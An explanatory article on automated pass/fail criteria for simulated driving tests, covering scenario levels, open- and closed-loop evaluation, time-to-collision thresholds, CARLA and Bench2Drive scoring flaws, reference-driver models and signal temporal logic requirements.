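# Automated pass/fail criteria for driving simulation, and passes that reflect luck rather than detection

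## How a simulated driving test is run and judged

An automated driving system (ADS) is the set of sensors and software that drives a vehicle in place of a human. Developers test these systems on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation, where a program imitates the road, the traffic and the car. Large developers run most of their test miles in simulation. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven more than 200 million autonomous miles on real roads. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's automated review software examines the millions of road miles its cars add each week, and tens of billions of simulated miles.

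In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They require manufacturers to use simulation, track tests and real-world trials to show that their systems are safe, and the virtual tools must meet credibility criteria (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A matching ISO standard, published in November, gives developers and authorities a common method for judging whether a simulator is trustworthy (Highways News, *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*).

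Even when a simulator is trustworthy, someone still has to decide what counts as driving well in it. According to the meeting records in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft UN rules rely more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. In practice, whoever builds the test largely decides what passes.

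### The parts of a test system

Transport Systems Catapult's *Regulating and Accelerating Development of Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), written for the British transport ministry, describes a complete system for simulated driving tests. The system starts with a scenario library, a database of traffic situations worth testing. A test generator picks a situation and varies its details, because an automated driving system can be sensitive to changes that a human driver would ignore, such as a pedestrian in different-coloured clothes or an overtaken vehicle that is 0.03 m closer to the kerb. The generator then gives the simulator the road layout, the weather, the other vehicles and everyone's starting position.

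The simulator then advances in small time steps. At each step, sensor models compute what the camera, radar or lidar (a laser rangefinder) would detect from the current position of the simulated car under test, which engineers call the ego vehicle. The automated driving system (ADS) receives these artificial readings as if they were real. In most designs, its first stage turns them into an object model, a list of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and road features with their positions and speeds. A planner chooses a path through those objects, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. A model of the vehicle's dynamics then computes how a real car would respond, and the simulator moves the ego vehicle accordingly, along with the other road users, before starting the next step.

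The simulator keeps a log throughout the test. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) represents this log as a sequence of pairs, (q₀, s₀), (q₁, s₁), …, (qₙ, sₙ), where q is the state of the ego vehicle at each step and s is the state of the objects around it, including their position and speed. The simulator places every object, so its record of their positions is exact and serves as the ground truth. The object model inside the ADS can differ from this record because the ADS relies only on sensor readings.

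The last part is the test oracle, the program or rule that turns the log into a verdict on whether the driving was acceptable.

Engineers sometimes leave out the sensor models and feed the planner an object model taken straight from the simulator, which is cheaper and avoids the hard problem of imitating sensors. Such a test can show whether the planner brakes for a pedestrian in that object model, but not whether the sensors would have detected the pedestrian. Testing the full ADS requires good artificial sensor data. In 2018, Transport Systems Catapult judged camera models sound for ordinary scenes but radar and lidar models well behind. Waymo (2026) has since introduced a generative model that produces both camera and lidar data, so a simulation can start from a real event and continue into one that never happened.

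### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

Two engineers can discuss a test described as "a car follows a truck round a bend", but a computer needs far more detail to run it. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) addresses this by separating three levels of description, and its terms for them became the usual ones.

A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as a car following a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. A logical scenario replaces the words with quantities, such as lane width, curve radius and each vehicle's position along the lane, and gives each a range. It can also specify how likely each value is and set conditions, so that "follows" becomes the requirement that the truck's position be greater than the car's. A concrete scenario gives each quantity a single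 value, for example a lane width of 3.5 m, a curve radius of 900 m and a truck 60 m ahead. A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones, so someone has to choose which to test.

Only a concrete scenario can be run in the simulator, and each execution of one is called a run. The word "concrete" is somewhat loose, though. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates scenarios that fix whole trajectories from scenarios that fix attributes. The difference matters here, since a test cannot fix the ego vehicle's trajectory in advance because it is meant to reveal that trajectory.

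Menzel and colleagues note that a concrete scenario becomes a test case only once somebody adds the expected behaviour. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025) likewise includes expected results among the necessary characteristics of a test case. A simulated run therefore cannot be judged a pass or a failure until an engineer has specified what the vehicle should do in that scenario.

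### Open loop and closed loop

The step-by-step cycle described above is a closed loop, meaning that what the ADS does at one step changes what it encounters at the next. If it brakes late, for example, the obstacle is nearer at the next step. Much published research uses open-loop evaluation, which needs fewer resources. The ADS proposes a plan for a fixed, usually recorded, scene, and a program scores the plan, which has no effect on what happens next in the scene. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, where traffic moves but does not react to you.

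Open-loop scoring is fast and repeatable, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that it cannot measure how errors accumulate, how road users interact, or whether a vehicle recovers from a mistake. It can also penalize good driving. If the recorded human passed an obstacle on the left, a plan that passes it safely on the right counts as an error. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this problem among the reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scoring disagree.

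*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for systems that had gone through both kinds of evaluation. Across seven systems, the traditional open-loop measure, which is the distance between the planned path and the path the recorded driver took, had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving. UniAD stayed closest to the recorded path but had the second-worst closed-loop score. The paper also cites an older result in which a simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, matched the best open-loop scores on a standard dataset.

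Newer open-loop scores check for collisions and for leaving the road instead of measuring distance from a human's path, and they agree much better with closed-loop scores. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two across eight systems. The sample is small, and some systems ranked differently in the two tests. SafeDrive, the most cautious of the group, fell from third in open loop to fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say that the closed-loop protocol used in the comparison counts slow driving separately, so the cause is uncertain.

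Closed-loop simulation is difficult partly because the other road users have to behave believably. Some can follow a script, such as a pedestrian sitting on a bench. But whether a driver on a roundabout gives way depends on how fast the ego vehicle has approached, which no script can anticipate. Transport Systems Catapult concluded that the programs controlling other road users must be almost as sophisticated as the ADS under test.

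Reactive traffic also prevents some crashes. If the ADS drifts into the middle of the road, an oncoming driver will probably steer out of the way, where a scripted car would have hit it. According to the report, the ADS has to be tested in realistic traffic, even though this might seem to make the test easier. The assessment must then include the ADS's effect on others, because a vehicle that forces its way through traffic has not driven acceptably, even if nobody hits it.

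### The test oracle

The 2018 Catapult report cited 25,000 virtual Waymo vehicles running at once and noted that paying a person to watch each one would be prohibitively expensive. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, add that human review is probably too subjective to be the main tool, especially for a regulator, who needs clear criteria that are the same for everybody. They conclude that "Automated evaluation is the only feasible option".

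*A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2024) defines a test as a subject, an environment, a task and an oracle. The oracle compares expected behaviour with actual behaviour and returns 1 if they are equal and 0 if they are not. Automating this verdict is often easy for ordinary software. If the subject is a function that adds two numbers, for example, the tester knows the right answer beforehand. But there is no single right way for a car to approach a cyclist. It may slow down, wait or overtake, and no two good drivers would follow exactly the same path. Software engineers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of stating correct behaviour in a form that a machine can check.

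Testers usually check particular properties of a drive rather than specify the whole drive. In the scheme of Li and colleagues, the oracle tests conditions on the sequence of states in the log and returns "pass" or "fail" for each property, so a single run can pass on collisions and fail on a traffic rule. The conditions are still hard to write. Myers and Saigol point out that existing regulations often appeal to a "careful and competent" driver, a standard that a script can't apply, and that most people accept breaking a road rule when the alternative is a crash.

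For their trial system, Myers and Saigol extended CARLA, a driving simulator, to write chosen values from each run to a plain data file. They put the rules in separate Python scripts that read the file afterwards. An engineer who changes a rule can therefore score old runs again without repeating them, as long as the file already contains everything the new rule needs. Myers and Saigol expected to need the speeds of road users, the distances between them and the time left before a collision. These values describe where things were and how they moved, but do not record what the ADS had perceived.

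Waymo's current oracle, the Critic, is a trained model instead of a set of scripts. It flags unsafe or unlawful driving as well as rough braking and clumsy turns. Waymo argues that without a discerning Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". But according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying model. This has practical advantages, but if the underlying model represents a kind of object badly, both the driving software and the Critic could miss it.

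Li and colleagues note that some test methods limit safety to one condition, that the ego vehicle hit nothing. An oracle can check this easily and the result is hard to dispute, but the condition can fail good driving and pass bad driving. Sometimes a collision is the correct choice, as when a car scrapes a crash barrier to avoid a person. Far more often, bad driving ends without a collision. The ADS may have passed a cyclist with centimetres to spare, braked hard for something it should have anticipated, or forced another driver to swerve. Myers and Saigol make "never cause a collision" only the first of five criteria, and they warn that the absence of a failure in a single run does not mean that the performance was acceptable. Li and colleagues add that where a test accepts many different outcomes, passing it "may simply be a matter of luck".

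### A pedestrian steps out

In a simple example, an ego vehicle 4.5 m long travels along a straight road at 12 m/s, about 43 km/h. Its path, the strip of road its body will pass over, is 2 m wide. A pedestrian steps out D metres ahead of the front bumper, starting 1.5 m to the side of that path, and walks straight across at 1.5 m/s. In Menzel's terms, this is a logical scenario in which only D is left open, and choosing a value for D makes it a concrete scenario.

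The ADS starts braking 0.5 s after it senses a hazard, and it then slows at a constant 6 m/s². At 12 m/s, the vehicle covers 12 × 0.5 = 6 m before braking starts. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, which here is 144/12 = 12 m. The vehicle therefore needs 18 m to stop.

Suppose an engineer picks a value for D and runs the simulation, and the log records no contact between the vehicle and the pedestrian. An oracle that checks only for collisions returns a pass, but this result doesn't show whether the vehicle detected the pedestrian or missed them by luck.

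## Rules and scores that turn one run into a verdict

An oracle that checks only for a collision needs little from the log, but most oracles check several things, in roughly the same way. Besides positions and speeds, the log can include each road user's heading and size, the colour of the traffic lights and each vehicle's lane. The oracle uses these records to calculate other quantities, such as the distance between two vehicles or how hard the ego vehicle is braking. It then compares each quantity with a limit and combines the results into a verdict. The simplest method is to fail the run if the ego vehicle breaks any limit at any step.

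Some checks take only a line or two of code. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the collision check tests whether the boxes around two vehicles overlap, and the speeding check compares a vehicle's speed with its lane's limit. The oracle in *From Particles to Perils* (2026) fails a run if the ego vehicle collides with another vehicle, crosses a solid lane marking, runs a red light, or stands still for more than 15 seconds despite having a feasible path ahead. The last rule is harder to program because it requires determining whether the vehicle could have moved.

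An oracle should also check that the intended scenario took place. If another car was supposed to cut in front of the ego vehicle and never did, the lack of a collision doesn't show that the ego vehicle can handle a cut-in. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides each scenario into three scenes, each a precondition for the next, and counts the scenario as realized only if all three occur. Most of the scenario-generation methods it compares produced at most the first two scenes. With this check, an oracle can label a run invalid instead of passing it.

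### Time-to-collision and minimum clearance

Two quantities appear in many oracles. Time-to-collision (TTC) is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 m behind a lorry and travelling 10 m/s faster has a TTC of 3 s, so it will hit the lorry in that time if neither changes speed. Minimum clearance is the shortest distance between the ego vehicle's body and any other object during the run.

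TTC and clearance rules each miss cases that the other catches. A car that overtakes a cyclist at 20 m/s with 20 cm to spare is never on course to hit the cyclist, so a TTC rule won't flag it. A clearance rule will, but it ignores speed. A 50 cm gap is normal when a car creeps past a wall in a car park but alarming on a motorway. The measured clearance also depends on how often the simulator writes to the log. At 20 entries per second, a car at 12 m/s moves 0.6 m between entries, so the log can miss the closest moment.

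Both measures need a threshold, and the pedestrian example from the previous section shows why the threshold is hard to choose. The car travels at 12 m/s, starts braking 0.5 s after it senses a hazard and needs 18 m to stop. Suppose the oracle fails any run in which TTC drops below a set value while the pedestrian is in the car's path.

In run A, the pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead and the ADS detects them immediately. The car stops 2 m short, which is the best it can do by braking. Its lowest TTC is about 0.8 s, when it is 4 m from the pedestrian and moving at 4.9 m/s.

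In run B, the pedestrian steps out 40 m ahead, but the ADS does not detect them for the first 1.5 s. The car starts braking after 2 s, when it is 16 m from the pedestrian. When the pedestrian leaves its path, the car is 12.3 m away and travelling at 10 m/s, so its lowest TTC is about 1.2 s.

| TTC threshold | Run A (prompt detection) | Run B (late detection) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | Fail | Fail |
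| 1.0 s | Fail | Pass |
| 0.7 s | Pass | Pass |

No TTC threshold can pass run A and fail run B, because run A is the better driving but has the lower TTC. A high threshold produces false failures, where the oracle fails good driving, and a low one produces false passes. An engineer can trade one error against the other but can't eliminate both with a TTC threshold alone.

Measuring the delay between the pedestrian stepping out and the car braking would also help. The delay is 0.5 s in run A and 2 s in run B, so a limit of 1 s would separate the two runs. But the limit works only if the car brakes because of the pedestrian. If the car happens to slow for a junction just as the pedestrian appears, the log will show a short delay even if the car never detected the pedestrian.

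### Questions beyond collisions

Transport Systems Catapult listed other questions that a test oracle might have to consider:

- Did the ADS drive too close to a cyclist, a parked car or a moving vehicle?
- Did it force another road user to take avoiding action?
- Did it brake heavily and, if so, should it have anticipated the cause sooner?
- Did it obey the traffic laws and, if it broke one, was that the right thing to do, for example to let an emergency vehicle through?

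Some of these questions are much easier for a program to answer than others. The first needs only a clearance limit, and the one about heavy braking needs only a deceleration limit. To check whether the ADS forced someone else to react, an oracle can test for another vehicle braking or swerving just after the ego vehicle enters its path. This is a heuristic, since the other driver may have braked for a different reason.

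Anticipation is harder to judge, because the oracle has to compare the run with what a more attentive driver would have done. Justified rule-breaking is also hard to judge. A program can easily detect that a car crossed a solid line, but an engineer has to write an exception for every situation in which crossing it was right. The oracle will fail sensible driving if those exceptions are too narrow and pass unjustified violations by the ADS if they are too broad.

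The Catapult report also warned that an ADS can make the right decision and still have a bad outcome because of unlikely events. It predicted that developers would gradually refine their oracles by comparing the verdicts with people's judgments of the same driving.

### Prescriptive and risk-based rules

Myers and Saigol tried to organize these questions into a system a regulator could use. The developer FiveAI had proposed a "Digital Highway Code", a measurable specification of good driving that would apply almost everywhere. Myers and Saigol thought this would need substantial work before anyone could rely on it, so they wrote separate rules for each scenario, which let an engineer consider only what matters in that scenario.

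They started from five criteria for good driving and gave each one a type of rule. The ADS must never break a prescriptive rule, so a single violation fails the run. A risk-based rule covers outcomes that are undesirable but sometimes acceptable, and it gives the run a severity level instead of failing it.

| Criterion | Type of rule | Result for a single run |
|---|---|---|
| Never cause a collision | Prescriptive | Any collision is a failure if the other road users behaved reasonably |
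| Allow for unreasonable behaviour by others | Risk-based | A collision receives a severity level |
| Obey traffic rules | Both | A violation is a failure if others behaved reasonably, and otherwise receives a severity level |
| Leave reasonable safety margins | Risk-based | A small margin receives a severity level, always lower than that of a collision |
| Be considerate to other road users | Risk-based | Disruptive or confusing driving receives a severity level |

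For severity, they suggest a scale such as the one in ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics. The scale runs from S0 (cosmetic damage) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).

The split between risk-based and prescriptive rules explains the warning that a run without a failure may still show unacceptable driving. Suppose an ADS passes a parked van with 30 cm to spare. The risk-based rule gives the run a low severity level, and no prescriptive rule applies. The close pass may be justified, for example if it left more room for a cyclist on the other side. But if the ADS passes that close in 40 runs out of 100, it drives badly, even though none of those runs is a failure. The problem is visible only in the rate, which a regulator would compare with the rate it is willing to tolerate.

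The tolerated rate for each severity level covers that level and everything worse. Otherwise, an ADS close to its limit for small safety margins could improve its record by having a collision instead.

In the trial system, the Python scripts that read CARLA's data files consist of assertions, which are statements that must be true, such as "the ego vehicle never exceeded the speed limit". The script reports a failure if an assertion is false. Software developers already test ordinary programs this way, so the rules fit into their existing tools. Engineers can also keep a library of assertions to reuse in many scenarios.

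Some rules need more than a simple comparison. For example, a script may need a model that estimates injuries to give a collision a severity level. A rule may also depend on the values in the concrete scenario, because another driver's manoeuvre can be reasonable at one speed and reckless at a higher one.

In their framework, Myers and Saigol don't specify how wide a road must be before an ADS may overtake a cyclist, or how much the ADS should slow down behind an erratic driver. They leave regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable.

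### Scores in CARLA and Bench2Drive

Researchers who compare driving systems mostly use benchmarks with fixed rules. CARLA's companion program, ScenarioRunner, attaches a list of criteria to each scenario. Each criterion is a small program that follows the ego vehicle and checks one thing, such as whether it collides or runs a red light. The scenario fails if the vehicle fails any criterion that the designer hasn't marked optional, or if time runs out.

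The CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems, gives a score instead of a simple pass or fail. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the driving score for a route is R × P, where R is the percentage of the route that the vehicle completed and P is a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. The current version calculates the factor as

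P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is the coefficient for that type. The previous version, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* documents, multiplied the score by a fixed factor for every infraction.

| Infraction | Multiplier in version 2.0 | Coefficient in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
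| Collision with another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Exceeding a scenario's time limit | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Suppose the ego vehicle completes 90% of a route, runs one red light and hits one car. Version 2.0 gives 90 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 37.8. Version 2.1 gives 90 / (1 + 0.4 + 0.7) = 42.9. If the vehicle instead completes the whole route but hits a pedestrian, it scores 50 in both versions, the same as a vehicle that drives half the route without an infraction and then stops.

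CARLA changed its scoring formula in March 2025 because teams had discovered that they could score higher by stopping early. Under version 2.0, a system that runs one red light in every tenth of the route would score 10.3 points if it stopped after 30% of the route but only 2.8 if it finished. Under version 2.1, it would score 13.6 points for stopping at 30% and 20 for finishing.

CARLA's new formula removes the incentive to stop early when infractions are spread along the route, but not when a serious one lies ahead. A system that has driven 80% of a route without an infraction scores 80 if it stops there. If it continues and hits a pedestrian in the last fifth, its score drops to 50.

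Time limits also affect the result. If a scenario blocks the ego vehicle for four minutes, the Leaderboard clears the way and applies a penalty. It ends the route if the vehicle does nothing for 180 simulated seconds or strays more than 30 m from the route. The oracle in *From Particles to Perils* allows only 15 seconds of standing still, so it would fail a car that waits a minute behind a parked van it could have passed, while the Leaderboard would let the run continue. When the benchmark software breaks down, the Leaderboard marks the route as crashed and can repeat it, so a technical fault doesn't have to count against the ADS.

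*Bench2Drive* (2024) is now a standard closed-loop benchmark for systems that use a single network to turn sensor data into a driving plan. It argues that driving scores on CARLA's long routes vary a lot by chance, and instead uses 220 short routes built around 44 kinds of situation. According to Wang and colleagues, its driving score still uses the older multiplying formula, so it is not comparable with a driving score on the current Leaderboard. The score also has two versions. One multiplies the score by 0.70 for each slow-driving infraction. The other reports slow driving separately and allows more time, so the same system scores higher.

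Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes a system completes without any infraction. This is closer to a pass/fail verdict than the driving score, because a system can't make up for a collision by covering more distance.

Neither number requires the ADS to have detected anything. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) tested a car that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the next point on the route. On a standard set of ten Bench2Drive routes, it scored 48.57 and completed two routes without an infraction. UniAD and VAD, two widely cited driving systems, scored 53.42 and 52.37 and completed three routes each.

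Newer systems do far better. TFv6 scored 94.47 on the full set of 220 routes and succeeded on 86% of them, which no blind car could plausibly match. But even a strong system's success on a route that a blind car can complete is not evidence that the system detected a hazard there.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found that UniAD's score on Bench2Drive came partly from steering supplied by the benchmark. Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes replaced a system's chosen steering angle with one that pointed towards the route. When they turned this feature off, UniAD's score fell from 53.42 to 19.76 and it completed no route successfully, while VAD's score barely changed.

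The benchmark's comfort score had a different fault. Bench2Drive divided each drive into one-second segments and counted a segment as comfortable if acceleration, turning and similar quantities stayed within limits. A stationary car meets all these limits, so a stuck system kept adding comfortable segments. Programming errors made this worse. For example, the software compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates about 57 times too high, so it counted almost all actual driving as uncomfortable. Across eight systems, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still. When the researchers fixed the errors and scored comfort by distance instead of time, the correlation fell to 0.06.

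According to *Driving on Registers* (2026), the open-loop benchmark NAVSIM takes a weighted average of measures such as comfort and progress, then multiplies it by a factor for each safety rule. If a collision gives a factor of zero, the whole score is zero, however smooth the rest of the plan is.

### Deciding whether a collision was preventable

If another driver swerves into the ego vehicle without warning, the crash may not reveal anything about the ADS. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, criticize the CARLA Leaderboard because it can't distinguish danger the vehicle could have avoided from danger it couldn't.

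One approach is to assign fault. The oracle in *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) estimates which vehicle caused a collision, and testers can configure it to ignore impacts at the rear of the ego vehicle. That setting matches the common assumption that the following driver is to blame, but it can also let bad driving pass. Transport Systems Catapult gives the example of an ADS that unexpectedly gives way at a clear junction and is hit from behind by a human driver.

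Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a more formal version in 2017 called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It defines reasonable driving as a set of mathematical rules. No collision should occur if everyone follows them, and a driver who breaks them is responsible for any crash that results. Myers and Saigol object that good drivers do more than avoid fault. For example, they usually avoid stopping just after a blind bend, even though the drivers behind have a duty not to hit them. An ADS gets no credit for such caution under an oracle based only on fault.

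Another approach puts a reference driver, a simple model of a competent human, into the same scenario. If the reference driver avoids the collision, the oracle treats it as preventable and fails an ADS that crashes. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, uses this method when another car cuts in, when the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, and when the car ahead brakes.

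The regulation's first driver model has only a few parameters. In a cut-in, the simulated driver treats up to 0.375 m of sideways movement from the lane centre as normal wandering. When the other car moves further than this, the driver takes 0.4 s to recognize the danger, defined as a time to collision below 2 s. The driver then takes 0.75 s to start braking and another 0.6 s to reach the full deceleration of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

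Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s when a car cuts in at 15 m/s, so the gap closes at 10 m/s. After recognizing the danger, the reference driver loses 7.5 m of the gap before braking starts, 5.5 m while the braking builds up and another 3.9 m before the two speeds match, so it needs a gap of about 17 m. If the gap is 19 m when the reference driver recognizes the danger, it avoids a collision, and an ADS that crashes has failed. If the gap is 15 m, the reference driver crashes too, and the collision counts as unpreventable.

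The simulated driver in this model does nothing until it recognizes a danger and then brakes as hard as it can, whereas careful people often slow down earlier. The regulation's second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, imitates careful drivers by braking gently at first and harder as the risk increases. Because it starts braking earlier, fewer collisions count as unpreventable.

Myers and Saigol objected to reference drivers for two reasons. A regulator would have to build a driving algorithm and then show that it was sound. Also, if an ADS had to do at least as well as the reference driver in every scenario, developers might have to copy how the reference driver makes decisions, which would discourage better designs.

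Regulation 157 partly addresses the first objection by keeping its models simple. They only have to brake, and only in three situations, which is a much smaller task than driving through a city. But the models still need to be checked against real drivers, and in 38 real near-crashes involving a cut-in, one of the two models generally braked later than the human drivers had. A criterion based on a model that brakes too late will allow crashes that people would have avoided.

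To run the reference driver, testers reduce real traffic to a few values, such as a constant speed for the other car. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) shows that the choice of values can also significantly change the simulation's outcome.

The second objection is weaker against this regulation than against the scheme Myers and Saigol had in mind. The reference driver only determines which collisions an ADS must avoid, and the ADS can avoid them in any way. It might, for example, slow down earlier or keep a longer gap so that it never needs to brake hard.

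Li and colleagues design tests that always have a safe solution, so they don't have to decide whether a collision was preventable. They measure how quickly the ego vehicle can brake and accelerate, then calculate the most difficult starting positions and speeds that still leave it a safe option. At a junction, for instance, they assume that the approaching car is travelling at the speed limit and that the car beyond the junction is stationary. Any collision in these tests is therefore the fault of the ADS. However, the method applies only to situations simple enough for someone to calculate that a safe option exists.

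The global rules of June 2026 apply to far more situations than Regulation 157. UNECE (2026) lists them as UN Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses and lorries. According to UN News, an ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Shortly before the vote, countries were still discussing how manufacturers should apply this standard. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal to have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply it, and to let them use either a reference driver or an approach based on behaviour. Under that proposal, two manufacturers could reach different verdicts on the same crash.

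### How well automated verdicts match human judgement

*How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) compared a common automated rule, which fails a run if the car leaves its lane, with the opinions of 50 people. Participants watched simulated drives on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset, and rated the safety of each drive from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe).

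On average, participants rated the passing runs as safer than the failing ones, so the rule captures part of what people mean by safe driving. But when a car left its lane, participants rated the drive as much less safe if there were obstacles on the road, while the rule returns the same failure either way. Obstacles made no significant difference to the ratings of passing runs.

The researchers also give examples of the rule passing driving that most people would call dangerous. One car ignores a speed bump at 50 km/h and heads towards solid posts, and another runs a red light. Both pass because they stay in their lanes.

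Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Participants felt significantly safer when they could control the car's speed, so their ratings depended partly on their sense of control. They could see how the car moved but not what the ADS had detected, a limitation the oracle shares.

*The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the lane rule as widely used to decide whether a test passes, and says that the oracle problem is still open.

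Automated checks agree with people more closely when the question is narrower. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026), two people and an automated oracle counted the traffic-rule violations in six simulated scenarios. All three gave the same count in four scenarios. In the other two, one person counted one violation fewer than the oracle. Six scenarios is a small sample, and counting violations is easier than deciding whether a car drove safely.

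*Bug2Scenario* (2026) reports a larger check, covering 169 failures that DriveFuzz, an automated testing tool, flagged in 1,000 simulations. Most were for running red lights or leaving the lane. Human reviewers disagreed with the tool's description of what had gone wrong in 13 cases and marked 19 as uncertain. They did not review the 831 runs that the tool had passed, so we can't estimate from this check how many of those passes were wrong.

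## Requirements written in temporal logic

Most of the rules so far are short scripts, and the programmer who writes a script decides what words such as "brake" and "within" mean. For example, the rule "Whenever a pedestrian is in the path, brake within 0.5 s" doesn't specify how near the pedestrian has to be or how hard the car must brake. Temporal logic is a notation that requires an engineer to state these decisions explicitly. A single program can then check any formula in the notation against a log.

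### Signals, predicates and operators

Signal temporal logic (STL) deals with signals, quantities that change over time, such as speed. Its simplest formula is a predicate, a comparison that is true or false at each moment. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives predicates the form f(x(t)) ≥ 0, where x(t) is the values of the signals at time t. For example, a limit of 13 m/s on the speed v becomes 13 − v ≥ 0.

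Three operators turn predicates into requirements:

- **Always (G).** G φ is true if φ is true at every moment of the run.
- **Eventually within (F).** F[0, 0.5] φ is true at time t if φ is true at least once between t and t + 0.5 s.
- **Implies (→).** φ → ψ is false only when φ is true and ψ is false.

Suppose an engineer decides that there is a hazard, h, when a pedestrian is in the car's path and less than 30 m ahead, and that braking means a deceleration b of at least 3 m/s². The requirement becomes

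G( h → F[0, 0.5] (b ≥ 3) )

In words, at every moment of the run, if there is a hazard, the deceleration must reach 3 m/s² at some point in the next half second. The table applies this requirement to an invented log with an entry every 0.25 s, so each half-second window covers three rows.

| Time (s) | Hazard | Deceleration (m/s²) | Hardest braking in the next 0.5 s | Margin over 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
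| 0.00 | No | 0.0 | 1.0 | Nothing required |
| 0.25 | Yes | 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.50 | Yes | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 3.2 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.00 | Yes | 5.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.25 | Yes | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.50 | No | 6.0 | – | Nothing required |
| 1.75 | No | 6.0 | – | Nothing required |

The run passes because the car brakes hard enough in time for every row with a hazard. The log has to continue for half a second after the hazard ends. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) defines "eventually" so that only moments inside the log count, so a run that stops too early can fail even if the car was about to brake.

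An exact notation doesn't prevent mistakes. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people who knew temporal logic to translate English requirements into formulas. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, a vehicle's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. A participant with a background in formal logic answered

F[0, 30]( (v > 100) → G[0, 20] (v > 100) )

The implication is true whenever the speed is 100 or less, so a parked car satisfies the formula. A car that stays above 100 for the whole 30 seconds also satisfies it, which means no vehicle can fail.

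### The robustness value

The same log also gives a robustness value, which measures how far the run is from violating the formula. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. For a predicate f(x(t)) ≥ 0, the value is f(x(t)). "Always" takes the smallest value over the run, and "eventually" takes the largest value in its window. An implication takes the larger of its second half's value and the negative of its first half's value. A yes/no condition such as h has no margin, so a common convention assigns it plus infinity when true and minus infinity when false.

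At 0.25 s in the table, the three decelerations in the window are 0.0, 1.0 and 3.2 m/s². Subtracting 3 gives −3.0, −2.0 and 0.2, and "eventually" takes the largest, 0.2. The other hazard rows have values of 2.0 or 3.0, and the rows without a hazard have plus infinity. "Always" takes the smallest row value, so the run's robustness value is 0.2 m/s².

With only a pass/fail verdict, this run would look the same as one with a value of 3. But if the car had braked 0.25 s later, the hardest braking in the first window would have been 1.0 m/s² and the value would have been −2.0. A small margin therefore means that a slight change could turn the pass into a failure. Automated search tools use these values to choose their next tests, moving towards settings where the margin shrinks. However, the value is in the units of the predicate. Here it measures how hard the car braked, so it doesn't directly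 show that the car used up its whole half second.

An early experiment with a real car shows how much the choice of measured quantity matters. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a 2019 version of Apollo, an open-source driving system, with a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing. Their formula was G(dist > 2.5 m), where dist is the distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests violated it. They then repeated seven tests on a track with a pedestrian dummy.

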